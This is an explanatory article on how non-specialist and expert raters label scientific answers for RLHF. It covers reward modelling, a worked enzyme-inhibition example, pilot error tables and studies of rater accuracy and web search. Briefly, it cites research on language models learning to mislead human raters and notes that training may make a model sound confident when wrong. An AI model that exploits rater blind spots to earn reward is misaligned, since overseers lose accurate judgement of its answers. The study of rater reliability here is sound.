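# Expert and Non-Expert Labelling of Scientific Answers: What Raters Can and Cannot Judge

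## What a preference label is and why scientific answers are hard to judge

Developers train and test AI language models partly on human opinion. A person reads a question and two answers written by a model, then records which answer is better, and this record is a preference label. Developers collect many such labels, fit a second model to them, and use the second model to train the first. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

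The method was developed for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is right or wrong, so the only way to rank them is to ask people. By contrast, the question of who is president of the United States has a correct answer. A scientific question also has a correct answer, but most people can read two answers to it carefully and still be able to choose between them only by which one they like.

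### From a choice to a score

In a typical labelling interface, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and compares them on a scale, often with five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some projects use eight points, which makes a tie impossible. Before training, developers commonly keep only which answer won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it, so a rater who was certain and one who was guessing produce the same label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) therefore recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for raters who use it. An honest non-specialist would probably use it often on scientific questions.

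Labels are expensive. Developers usually buy them from companies that recruit and instruct the raters. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with much of the early batches thrown away. A new model also tends to need new labels, because models write differently and developers want raters to compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Developers who want specialists to do all the judging must therefore expect to pay them more than once.

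*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists ordinary annotators, experts, other AI models and automatic verifiers as possible sources of preference labels. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is on file, a developer can label the correct answer as the winner without a rater. Labelling is harder for questions that have no such check.

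Once the labels are in, the developer fits a reward model to them: a model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The usual recipe takes a language model and adds a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a question and an answer into one number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests, connects scores to choices. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

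$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If a rater picked A over B, the penalty is 0.31 when the model scored A one point higher than B, and 1.31 when it scored A one point lower. Training lowers the total penalty over all the pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

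The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a question changes nothing, and there is no score above which an answer counts as correct. The score also reflects whatever the raters were responding to, which may not be the quality of the chemistry if they could not judge it. They may instead have responded to how confident an answer sounded, a likely alternative given that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

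Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring answers, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per question. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each method applies the raters' judgement, including their mistakes, to answers that no rater has seen.

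### Raters, gold labels and false positives

A non-specialist rater is a competent adult paid to judge answers in a field they have no training in. The term implies nothing about intelligence or diligence. For example, a seismologist with thirty years' experience is a non-specialist rater for questions about enzymes. An expert rater has advanced training in the question's field.

To measure how accurate raters are, researchers compare their verdicts with a gold label, the best available verdict on whether an answer is correct. Its source varies with the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and compared their judgments with the verdict of three to five readers who had no time limit. For computer programs, they used tests instead, with an average of 34 per problem. In the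 sciences, a gold label usually comes from experts who have had time to think. These experts can also be wrong, and the reliability of any gold label depends on how it was produced.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. If 50 of 200 answers are wrong and a rater accepts 20 of those 50, the false positive rate is 40%, regardless of how the rater judged the 150 correct answers. When raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, the corresponding mistake is picking the wrong one.

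Wen and colleagues also distinguish between correctness, the ratings people give under time pressure, and a reward model's score. Developers use ratings because establishing correctness costs too much at scale, and scores because people are too slow to rate every answer during training. Each substitution allows a gap between what is correct and what looks correct.

### An enzyme question

Here is a question on which that gap is easy to see. *An inhibitor binds only the enzyme–substrate complex, and it is present at twice its inhibition constant. What happens to Vmax and Km?*

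An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It binds the molecule it acts on, the substrate, and the resulting enzyme–substrate complex goes on to release the product. The Michaelis–Menten equation gives the rate v of the reaction at substrate concentration [S]:

$$v = \frac{V_{max}\,[S]}{K_m + [S]}$$

Vmax is the rate the reaction approaches when there is so much substrate that nearly every enzyme molecule is occupied. Km is the substrate concentration at which the reaction runs at half of Vmax. An inhibitor slows the enzyme down, and its inhibition constant measures how tightly it binds, with a smaller constant meaning tighter binding.

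The correct answer is that Vmax and Km both fall threefold. A model could just as fluently write the wrong answer, that Vmax falls threefold and Km is unchanged.

Both answers are right about Vmax. When the inhibitor concentration is twice the inhibition constant, two enzyme-substrate complexes have inhibitor bound for every one that doesn't. The blocked complexes make no product, so only a third of the enzyme is working even with unlimited substrate.

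They differ on Km. The inhibitor ties up enzyme-substrate complexes, so more free enzyme binds substrate to restore the balance. The enzyme therefore behaves as if it bound its substrate more tightly, and reaches half of its new, lower maximum rate at a lower substrate concentration. Biochemists call this type of inhibitor uncompetitive. According to *Biochemistry*, a set of university course pages (Jakubowski, 2014), it divides both Vmax and Km by 1 + I/K, where I is the inhibitor's concentration and K is its inhibition constant. When I/K is 2, both are divided by 3.

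The wrong answer correctly describes a *noncompetitive* inhibitor, which binds the free enzyme and the enzyme-substrate complex equally well. It removes the same fraction of each, so the balance between them does not shift and Km stays the same. *A Fragment-Based Screen for Inhibitors of Escherichia coli N5-CAIR Mutase*, a drug-discovery paper, prints the equations for the two types one after the other. Both equations divide Vmax by the same factor, and they differ only in whether they also divide Km by it.

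This small difference in wording matters a lot in the laboratory. At a substrate concentration of one tenth of the original Km, the correct answer implies that the inhibitor slows the reaction by about 15%, because there is little complex for it to bind, while the wrong answer implies 67%. A chemist who trusted the wrong answer would expect a drug to work under conditions where it does very little.

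### What a rater can look up

A non-specialist can settle part of this with a search engine. Any biochemistry textbook gives the meanings of Vmax and Km and the classification of inhibitors. The table *Summary of competitive, non-competitive and uncompetitive inhibition models* in the Assay Guidance Manual, a handbook for drug-discovery laboratories, defines each type of inhibitor by what it binds. A search works for these claims because they are already written down in roughly the words a rater would type.

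The rest requires reasoning specific to the field. The rater has to see that the word "only" in the question identifies the type of inhibitor, and that the type determines what happens to Km. They then have to work out that "twice its inhibition constant" gives a factor of three, although a factor of two looks more natural. A student who has taken a course in enzyme kinetics would do this in about a minute, but someone who hasn't may not notice that there is anything to work out.

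Which of the two sorts a claim belongs to depends partly on who is checking it. A person who knows the word "uncompetitive" can find the formula at once and then needs only arithmetic. But the question does not contain the word, and knowing to search for it requires some biochemistry.

Without it, a rater is likely to search for what the answers contain. Suppose they type in something like "inhibitor lowers Vmax, Km unchanged". One page that fits is *Assessment of Enzyme Inhibition*, a review of how to measure the effects of inhibitors. It correctly describes an inhibitor that binds to the enzyme–substrate complex and lowers Vmax without affecting Km. The inhibitor in the question also binds to this complex, and the wrong answer gives the same effect, so the rater approves that answer with more confidence than before the search. They have missed that the inhibitor on the page also binds to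 the free enzyme.

The vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because "uncompetitive" and "noncompetitive" look like synonyms to an outsider. Biochemists also disagree about what "noncompetitive" means. The same review criticizes authors who extend it to "mixed" inhibitors, which bind the free enzyme and the enzyme-substrate complex unequally and can raise or lower Km. A rater who checks a second page may therefore find that it seems to contradict the first, and be unable to tell whether the conflict is about enzymes or only about how a word is used. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that checking facts often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

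### True, supported, better

So far the rater's task has been to judge whether an answer is true. Labelling projects often ask raters to judge something else, and the enzyme question shows how much the verdicts can differ.

A rater may have to say whether an answer is *supported* by the sources it cites. This is easier because it requires comparing two pieces of text rather than doing independent research, which is why Nakano and colleagues gave their raters this task. But if the wrong answer about the enzyme came with a quotation from the review's passage on noncompetitive inhibition, a careful reader would find the claim in the source, almost word for word, and mark it as supported. The passage does not really support the answer, because it concerns a different inhibitor, but a rater who could see that would hardly need the citation. A correct answer can also be unsupported, if it is given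 without any reference.

A rater may instead be asked which answer is *better*, and a preference label records that choice. The choice combines accuracy with clarity, completeness, length and tone, and each rater decides privately how much weight to give each. It is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If an expert compared the wrong enzyme answer with a third, which says that Vmax doubles and Km rises, they would rightly choose the former because it at least has Vmax right. The resulting label would be a sound record of which answer is better, but not proof that the chosen answer is correct.

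If correctness matters, a project should therefore ask raters about it in a separate question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends collecting a separate rating for each dimension or, if a project needs a single overall judgement, telling raters how to weigh the dimensions, for instance by putting accuracy before fluency. Either method makes it clearer what a label means, but neither helps a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge, such as what an uncompetitive inhibitor does to Km.

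## Measuring how often non-specialist raters are wrong

The enzyme question shows how a careful rater can approve a wrong answer, but not how often this happens. The rate depends on the field, the model that wrote the answers and the people judging them. A project that plans to use non-specialist raters should therefore measure this rate in a pilot before buying labels in bulk. A few hundred answers are enough to reveal a serious problem, though not to measure it precisely.

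### Running a pilot

The pilot should use questions drawn at random from those the raters will later label, and answers from the model the project intends to train. Errors planted by a researcher may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. A set of deliberately difficult questions would make raters look less accurate than they are on ordinary ones.

The project then needs a gold label for every answer, and one expert's verdict is not enough. In the chemistry benchmark *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions, which came from research papers they had not seen. On average, a chemist chose the labelled answer 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94% of the questions. Two or three chemists were wrong on 414 questions, and on 321 of these they picked different wrong options. Mistakes like these tend to cancel out in a vote. A project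 that relied on a single chemist would count some of that chemist's errors as its raters' errors.

The experts should not know who or what wrote the answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that doctors had answered on an online platform for patients. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source, and their ratings of the AI's and doctors' answers did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

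Raters should work blind too, without seeing an answer's source, its gold label or anyone else's verdict. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels swayed people's ratings of the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. Otherwise, the pilot should match the conditions of the real job, including pay, time limit and tools, because a rater with 20 minutes of web search per answer will make different mistakes from one who can't search.

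Each rater then says whether each answer is correct, and the project compares these verdicts with the gold labels. It should count errors on correct answers and errors on wrong answers separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide most of the pilot's findings.

### Reading the error table

Suppose a pilot covers 200 answers, of which 150 are correct. The raters approve 135 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

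| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 135 | 30 | 165 |
| Rejected | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The raters were right about 135 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. A rater who approved every answer without reading it would score 75%, the share of answers that are correct. The raters' accuracy is only 2.5 percentage points above this accept-everything baseline.

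Even that small gain could be luck. The raters' verdicts differ from the baseline only on the 35 answers they rejected, where they were right 20 times and wrong 15. Someone who judged those 35 answers by coin toss would do at least as well about one time in four.

The false positive rate is much more informative. The project paid the raters to catch errors, but they approved 30 of the 50 wrong answers, or 60%. They had some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, since they approved 90% of the correct answers, and raters with no such ability would approve both at the same rate.

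Because only 50 answers were wrong, this estimate is rough. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n items is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin would take four times as many wrong answers, or 200, and if the same share of answers is wrong, the experts would have to check 800 to find them. Adding raters is cheaper but helps less. If ten people judge the same 50 wrong answers, the project has 500 judgements but still only 50 wrong answers, and nearly everyone may mistake some of those for correct ones.

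Anyone who uses the labels also needs to know how many of the approved answers are wrong. In this pilot, 30 of the 165 approved answers (18%) were wrong, compared with 25% of all the answers, so the raters' approval reduced the risk of error but left most of it.

Both this share and the accuracy depend on how good the model is. Suppose a better model gets 90% of its answers right and the raters' two error rates stay the same. Out of 200 answers, they approve 162 of the 180 correct ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 85%, but the accept-everything baseline rises to 90%, so the project would make fewer mistakes by accepting every answer. A project should therefore carry over the two error rates from one model to the next, and can use them to correct later totals. It should still repeat the pilot periodically, because a better model may make errors that are harder to see.

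The rates in the table also give a rough forecast for preference labels. Suppose a rater sees one correct and one wrong answer, judges each separately, prefers the one they approve, and tosses a coin if they approve or reject both. They would approve only the correct answer 36% of the time and only the wrong one 6% of the time, and toss a coin for the other 58% of pairs. They would therefore choose the correct answer 65% of the time, and about a third of the labels on such pairs would train the reward model to score the wrong answer higher. Real raters compare the two answers directly and may do better or worse, so a project that collects preferences should include some pairs like this in its pilot.

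### What studies in medicine and science have found

The main experiment by Shekar and colleagues is the closest published research to such a pilot. Four physicians first rated the 150 AI answers as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, which put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then combined 30 answers from each group with 30 written by doctors. About 100 members of the public each saw ten of these answers at random and said whether each was valid, without knowing its source.

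These lay raters called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. On an even mix of the two, their verdicts would match the physicians' 54% of the time, compared with 50% for calling every answer valid. They called the doctors' own answers valid only 81% of the time. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the advice in a low-accuracy answer as in a high-accuracy one.

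The 87% figure probably overstates how often the participants were fooled. An answer could fall into the low-accuracy group because most physicians chose "maybe", even if none called it inaccurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and in the same project this knowledge made physicians harsher. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been acceptable. Still, the small gap between 95% and 87% is hard to explain unless the participants were largely unable to see the differences in accuracy that the physicians saw.

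Other studies have asked non-specialists to answer difficult questions. This differs from judging an answer, but the tasks are related because picking an option means deciding that it is right. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer 1,604 questions, each with several correct options. The workers had to spend at least two minutes on each question and could look things up, but not with an AI model. They found the exact set of correct options 17.9% of the time. Of the options they ticked, 60.6% were correct, which is better than chance. Random ticks would be right between 32% and 44% of the time in the five subject areas with a fixed number of options.

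Only the biomedical questions concern science, and they ask which subject headings fit a research article. The others cover news, law, toxic language and reading comprehension. The texts average about 2,500 words, so some workers may have failed because they lacked patience rather than knowledge. The gap between the two scores still shows how errors build up when a verdict has several parts. If a rater judges each claim correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, they will judge all five claims in an answer correctly only 33% of the time.

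GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is closer to the task of judging scientific answers. Specialists wrote the questions so that a search engine would not reveal the answers. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, report that skilled non-experts chose the right option 34% of the time, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding wrong answers they later attributed to their own mistakes or to flaws in the question.

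These figures come from questions designed to stump non-experts, so they show how high the error rate can get rather than how high it usually is. The popular "Diamond" subset of 198 questions is even less suitable for measuring human error, because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly.

In one physics study, the answers were plainly wrong, but nobody measured how lay raters would judge them. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues set up two versions of ChatGPT to answer from fringe physics papers. One dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine-structure constant, a number in the quantum theory of light and matter that no accepted theory can predict. The researchers gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of work outside the mainstream,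 and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with standard physics. They put eleven questions to these versions and to ordinary ChatGPT, and two physicists marked the answers out of ten.

The ordinary answers mostly scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe answers scored close to zero. In the fringe answer to whether the LIGO observatory has detected gravitational waves, for example, the signals are real but are caused by waves in a field or in the vacuum rather than in spacetime. Like the wrong answer about the enzyme, this answer starts with something true, and only someone who knows the theory would notice where it goes wrong.

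Collins and colleagues conclude that lay users could not tell the difference. They infer this from the team's own non-physicists, who could not have done so without help. The inference is plausible but untested, and a proper test would be easy to run because the answers and the experts' marks already exist and only the lay raters are missing. The physicists had also chosen the fringe papers and written the questions, so they could probably tell which answers were which when they marked them.

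### What raters go by when they cannot check

Most of the users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One participant sometimes noticed because the wording seemed strange. When a wrong answer doesn't sound strange, a rater has to judge by other features of the text, such as how confident, long or technical it is.

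To find out whether a feature misleads raters, researchers have to vary it and compare the raters' verdicts with more reliable ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this for assertiveness. They gave language models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked online workers to mark the factual errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive.

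The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers apparently took a hesitant tone as a sign of error, even though the cautious answers were more accurate.

These answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which an ordinary reader can at least partly check. Non-specialists can check less of a scientific answer, so the effect of tone could well be larger there, but the experiment did not test that. The models it used are also several generations old.

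Length has a similar effect on confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice and came from a range of academic subjects in which most participants had no expertise, and the rest were trivia. In one experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the certainty of its wording, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. People also overestimated the answers' accuracy when they saw the AI's usual explanations.

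The models' internal probabilities gave some indication of which answers were likely to be right, but their usual explanations left this out. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to express more doubt when those probabilities were lower, people became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It is therefore reasonable for raters to rely on tone if it reflects the model's probabilities, but training on the raters' choices may make the model sound confident in every answer.

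*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported errors on right and wrong answers separately, as a pilot should. Twenty-four professionals judged an AI's answers to 15 reasoning problems, and the AI's conclusion was wrong on seven of them. According to the study's statistical estimates, the professionals accepted correct answers between 71% and 81% of the time, depending on length. They rejected wrong answers only 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. The false positive rate, as defined in the table above, therefore ranged from 46% to 75%.

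This does not show that medium-length answers are safer. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length, so one unusually obvious error could produce the pattern. The difference between right and wrong answers is better supported because it appears at every length. The problems needed no specialist knowledge, which makes it more worrying that the participants missed so many errors.

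The effect of fluency is harder to isolate, because making an answer smoother often changes what it claims. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds, and found that they recognized fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible, though other differences between the chatbots may have contributed. Participants in the medical study found the high-accuracy AI answers easiest to understand, then the low-accuracy ones, then the doctors', and the share they called valid followed the same order. Three averages are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people partly treat ease of understanding as a sign that an answer is right.

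The evidence on technical vocabulary is mixed. Hosking and colleagues also told models to write either in simple language or in long words and technical terms. Workers gave the complex versions somewhat higher overall scores but did not report significantly fewer factual errors in them. When the researchers checked the answers themselves, they found fewer errors in the complex ones. On this evidence, jargon is mainly a concern when a project asks raters which answer is better, rather than whether an answer is accurate. A string of citations may have a similar effect on raters.

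Non-specialists may also judge scientific conclusions more generously than researchers do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that, after adjusting for how conclusions were worded, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the conclusions of scientific studies as less credible and less widely applicable than laypeople did. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how widely they thought the conclusions applied, so scientific training alone may not make readers more careful.

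Asking raters how sure they are may not help a project filter out bad labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, people's confidence stayed about the same whether or not the comment contained a fallacy. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Participants were right about half the time, and they were equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. Neither task is quite the same as judging scientific correctness, so a pilot should check whether confidence predicts accuracy before a project relies on it.

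### What non-specialists judge well

Non-specialists can still be useful raters, because much of what matters in an answer takes no knowledge of the field to judge. Hosking and colleagues occasionally included an answer to a different question, and workers rated it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Workers also agreed closely on whether a model had refused a request, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, since they can all make the same mistake, but they can spot a refusal just by reading the answer, which is often not true of a factual error.

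Non-specialists are also good at judging clarity, and may be better at it than experts. Their ratings are the ones that matter when an explanation is meant for the public. Participants in the medical study rated how well they understood the answers, giving the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 and the two groups of AI answers 4.58 and 4.48. A standard readability formula had shown no significant difference between the three groups.

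These judgements can affect others. When workers saw the misplaced answers, they correctly marked them as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither could depend on which question had been asked. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then find faults to match. Asking a separate question about correctness is worthwhile for other reasons, but it does not guarantee that raters will judge correctness separately.

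Non-specialists often miss plain contradictions, even though these should be easy to find by comparing one part of the answer with another. Neither an assertive tone nor complex language changed how many contradictions the workers reported, which is a good sign. But Friedman and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning above it intact. An attentive reader could have caught every one by checking whether the last line followed from the rest, yet the participants, who earned $70 an hour, missed about half of them at best. Raters can probably do better if the instructions tell them to make this comparison, and a pilot can test whether they do.

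Non-specialists can also do well on factual claims that have been publicly debated. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) collected thousands of judgements from online workers on the truth of public statements, including some about COVID-19. The workers' verdicts often matched those of professional fact-checkers, and their work improved with experience. Journalists have usually covered such statements in everyday language, so a worker who doubts one can look it up.

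## Letting raters search the web themselves

A project could also let raters search the web when they judge scientific answers, which would require little beyond extra time. Experiments on news, medicine and law suggest that searching sometimes makes people more accurate, but can also make them surer of a wrong answer.

### Where searching has helped

The most encouraging result is for news articles. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate about 370 articles on how misleading they were. One group only read each article. Another also had to search for evidence and paste a link to the best they found, and this group's ratings agreed more closely with those of professional journalists. The average rating of 16 or more searchers predicted a journalist's ratings better than the average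 of three other journalists did.

The raters who searched may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the gain. The search task had more complicated instructions, so more people gave up or failed the entry test. The researchers had to assign 2,185 people to it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for the group that only read.

Searching can also backfire. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that looking up a false news story could raise belief in it by about 20%, mainly among people whose search engine returned low-quality pages. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so to some extent it seems to have made people more trusting in general rather than better at telling true stories from false ones.

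In medicine, searching the web had a small benefit. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave each of 5,000 American adults a description of a health problem written in under 50 words of simple English. Participants named up to three likely diagnoses, searched the web for 12 minutes on average, and answered again. The share who included the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Their judgement of how urgently the patient needed care did not improve. Primary care doctors, who worked without the internet, got 96% of the diagnoses right.

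Most participants (85%) kept their original diagnosis, while 9.6% switched from a wong one to a right one. Another 5.4% switched from a right one to a wrong one, which offset more than half of the improvement. The study had no group that reconsidered without searching, so reconsidering alone may account for some of the gain.

Scientific questions can be much harder than these. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that skilled non-experts scored not far above chance on GPQA, even after long searches. Unlike raters, none of these searchers had an AI model's answer in front of them.

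### Twenty minutes to check an answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested a setup much closer to a labelling job. They hired 106 UK freelancers, who had all completed a small trial version, and gave them 48 two-option questions over several weeks. There were 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the text into a search engine.

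Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and moved the slider again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, nine in each field. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and set the slider once more.

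On average, participants who searched the web themselves put more than half of their confidence on the correct option 74% of the time. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have been right 75% of the time. Each participant did about 16 hours of research and was paid at least $840.

The participants did not necessarily agree with the model every time. A participant who correctly rejected three of the 12 wrong answers and mistakenly rejected three of the 36 right ones would also score 75%. When a model is usually right, raters have many more chances to reject a right answer than to catch a wrong one, so even a few mistaken rejections can cancel out the correct ones.

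Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose on average when they read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase after research was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart.

A project that tracked only average confidence in the correct option would miss this problem. Suppose a rater's confidence in the model's answer rises from 70% to 85% on every question, whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right three-quarters of the time, the rater's average confidence in the correct option rises from 60% to 67.5%. The rater appears to have improved, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence in the model's wrong answers has also risen to 85%.

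Bonuses did not solve the problem either. The researchers recruited in two waves and offered the 39 people in the second wave $15 for each correct answer, on top of the basic $17.50 per question. These participants also became more confident in wrong answers after searching, and their accuracy was about the same.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, describes ten more people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answer. They averaged 73% on questions where unaided judgement is only slightly better than chance. Searching can therefore teach non-specialists a lot, but people who had also read GPT-4's answer did hardly any better.

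The ten people's scores also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who saw only the AI's answer before searching. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The narrower spread among those who saw the AI's answer suggests that reading the same answer led people to similar verdicts, including the same mistakes. But ten people are too few to prove this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

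### Why finding nothing made raters more confident

Participants' written explanations show how confidence in a wrong answer could grow. One followed every suggested line of research and found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so they concluded that the AI must be right and that 100% confidence would have been justified. Another admitted that their research had not brought them close to an answer, and went with the AI because it was usually correct.

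Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a rater's research would expose 30% of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the rater finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 0.81$$

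If the research would expose only 10% of wrong answers, the figure is 77%. A careful rater should therefore become slightly more confident in an answer after a search that finds no error, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. Becoming much more confident is a mistake, especially in a field where the rater would not recognize a contradiction.

The evidence raters find can also mislead them. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. For instance, a rater who confirms the Vmax part of the wrong enzyme answer still doesn't know whether the Km part is right.

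Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The explanations support this, but the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from bias rather than the difficulty of law and surgery. That would require a randomly chosen group to research the same questions before seeing the answer.

### Suggested questions to research

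For about half of the 106 participants, GPT-4's answer also came with six questions to research, each with a priority. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

These guidelines did not help. The group that had them scored 73%, and the one-point difference from the other group could easily be chance. In the first wave, the group with guidelines scored significantly lower, 72% compared with 74%. The second wave showed no significant difference, but the researchers had changed both the pay and the instructions by then, so it is hard to say why the two waves differed.

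The quality of the guidelines is part of the explanation. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers asked experts which guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The experts picked only 39% of all the guidelines, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. They picked ten of the 18 guidelines on surgery but only four of the 18 on Lojban. A model that has misunderstood a question cannot easily suggest where its mistake might be. A rater who follows all six guidelines may therefore spend most of the 20 minutes confirming points that were not in doubt.

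One limit of the experiment is that its questions had two options, so a rater who correctly rejected the model's answer automatically had the right one. Someone judging a free-form answer may suspect an error without knowing the correct answer. The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so raters would have to be more accurate to improve on their answers. The experiment also tested simple forms of help on people who mostly had no background in the subjects. Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better procedures.

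### Questioning the model

An earlier experiment had suggested that non-specialists could do much better than the model they were checking. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question an AI assistant as much as they liked before answering, but did not let them search the web. On exam questions from many academic and professional subjects, people scored 57% alone and the model scored between 57% and 66%, depending on how the researchers prompted it. People working with the model scored 75%.

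Participants said it helped to ask for specific facts and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. But Recchia and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts found that participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Bowman's team found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

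Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the gain: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The arithmetic fits surprisingly well. Each question had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others will score 57%. If that person replaces the guesses with answers from a model that is right 57% of the time, the score becomes

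$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

which is what the participants achieved. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions the person doesn't know as on the others, which is probably generous. The transcripts don't settle the matter either, because people may simply have asked more about harder questions. Still, nobody needs to detect a single flaw in the model's reasoning to produce a gain of this size.

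This strategy works only if the rater knows things that the model doesn't. A non-specialist judging answers about enzymes knows very few such things, and even fewer when the model is better. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well alone, since they wanted to study people who needed help. They told the others the correct answer after each question, which a labelling project cannot do when it doesn't have the answers.

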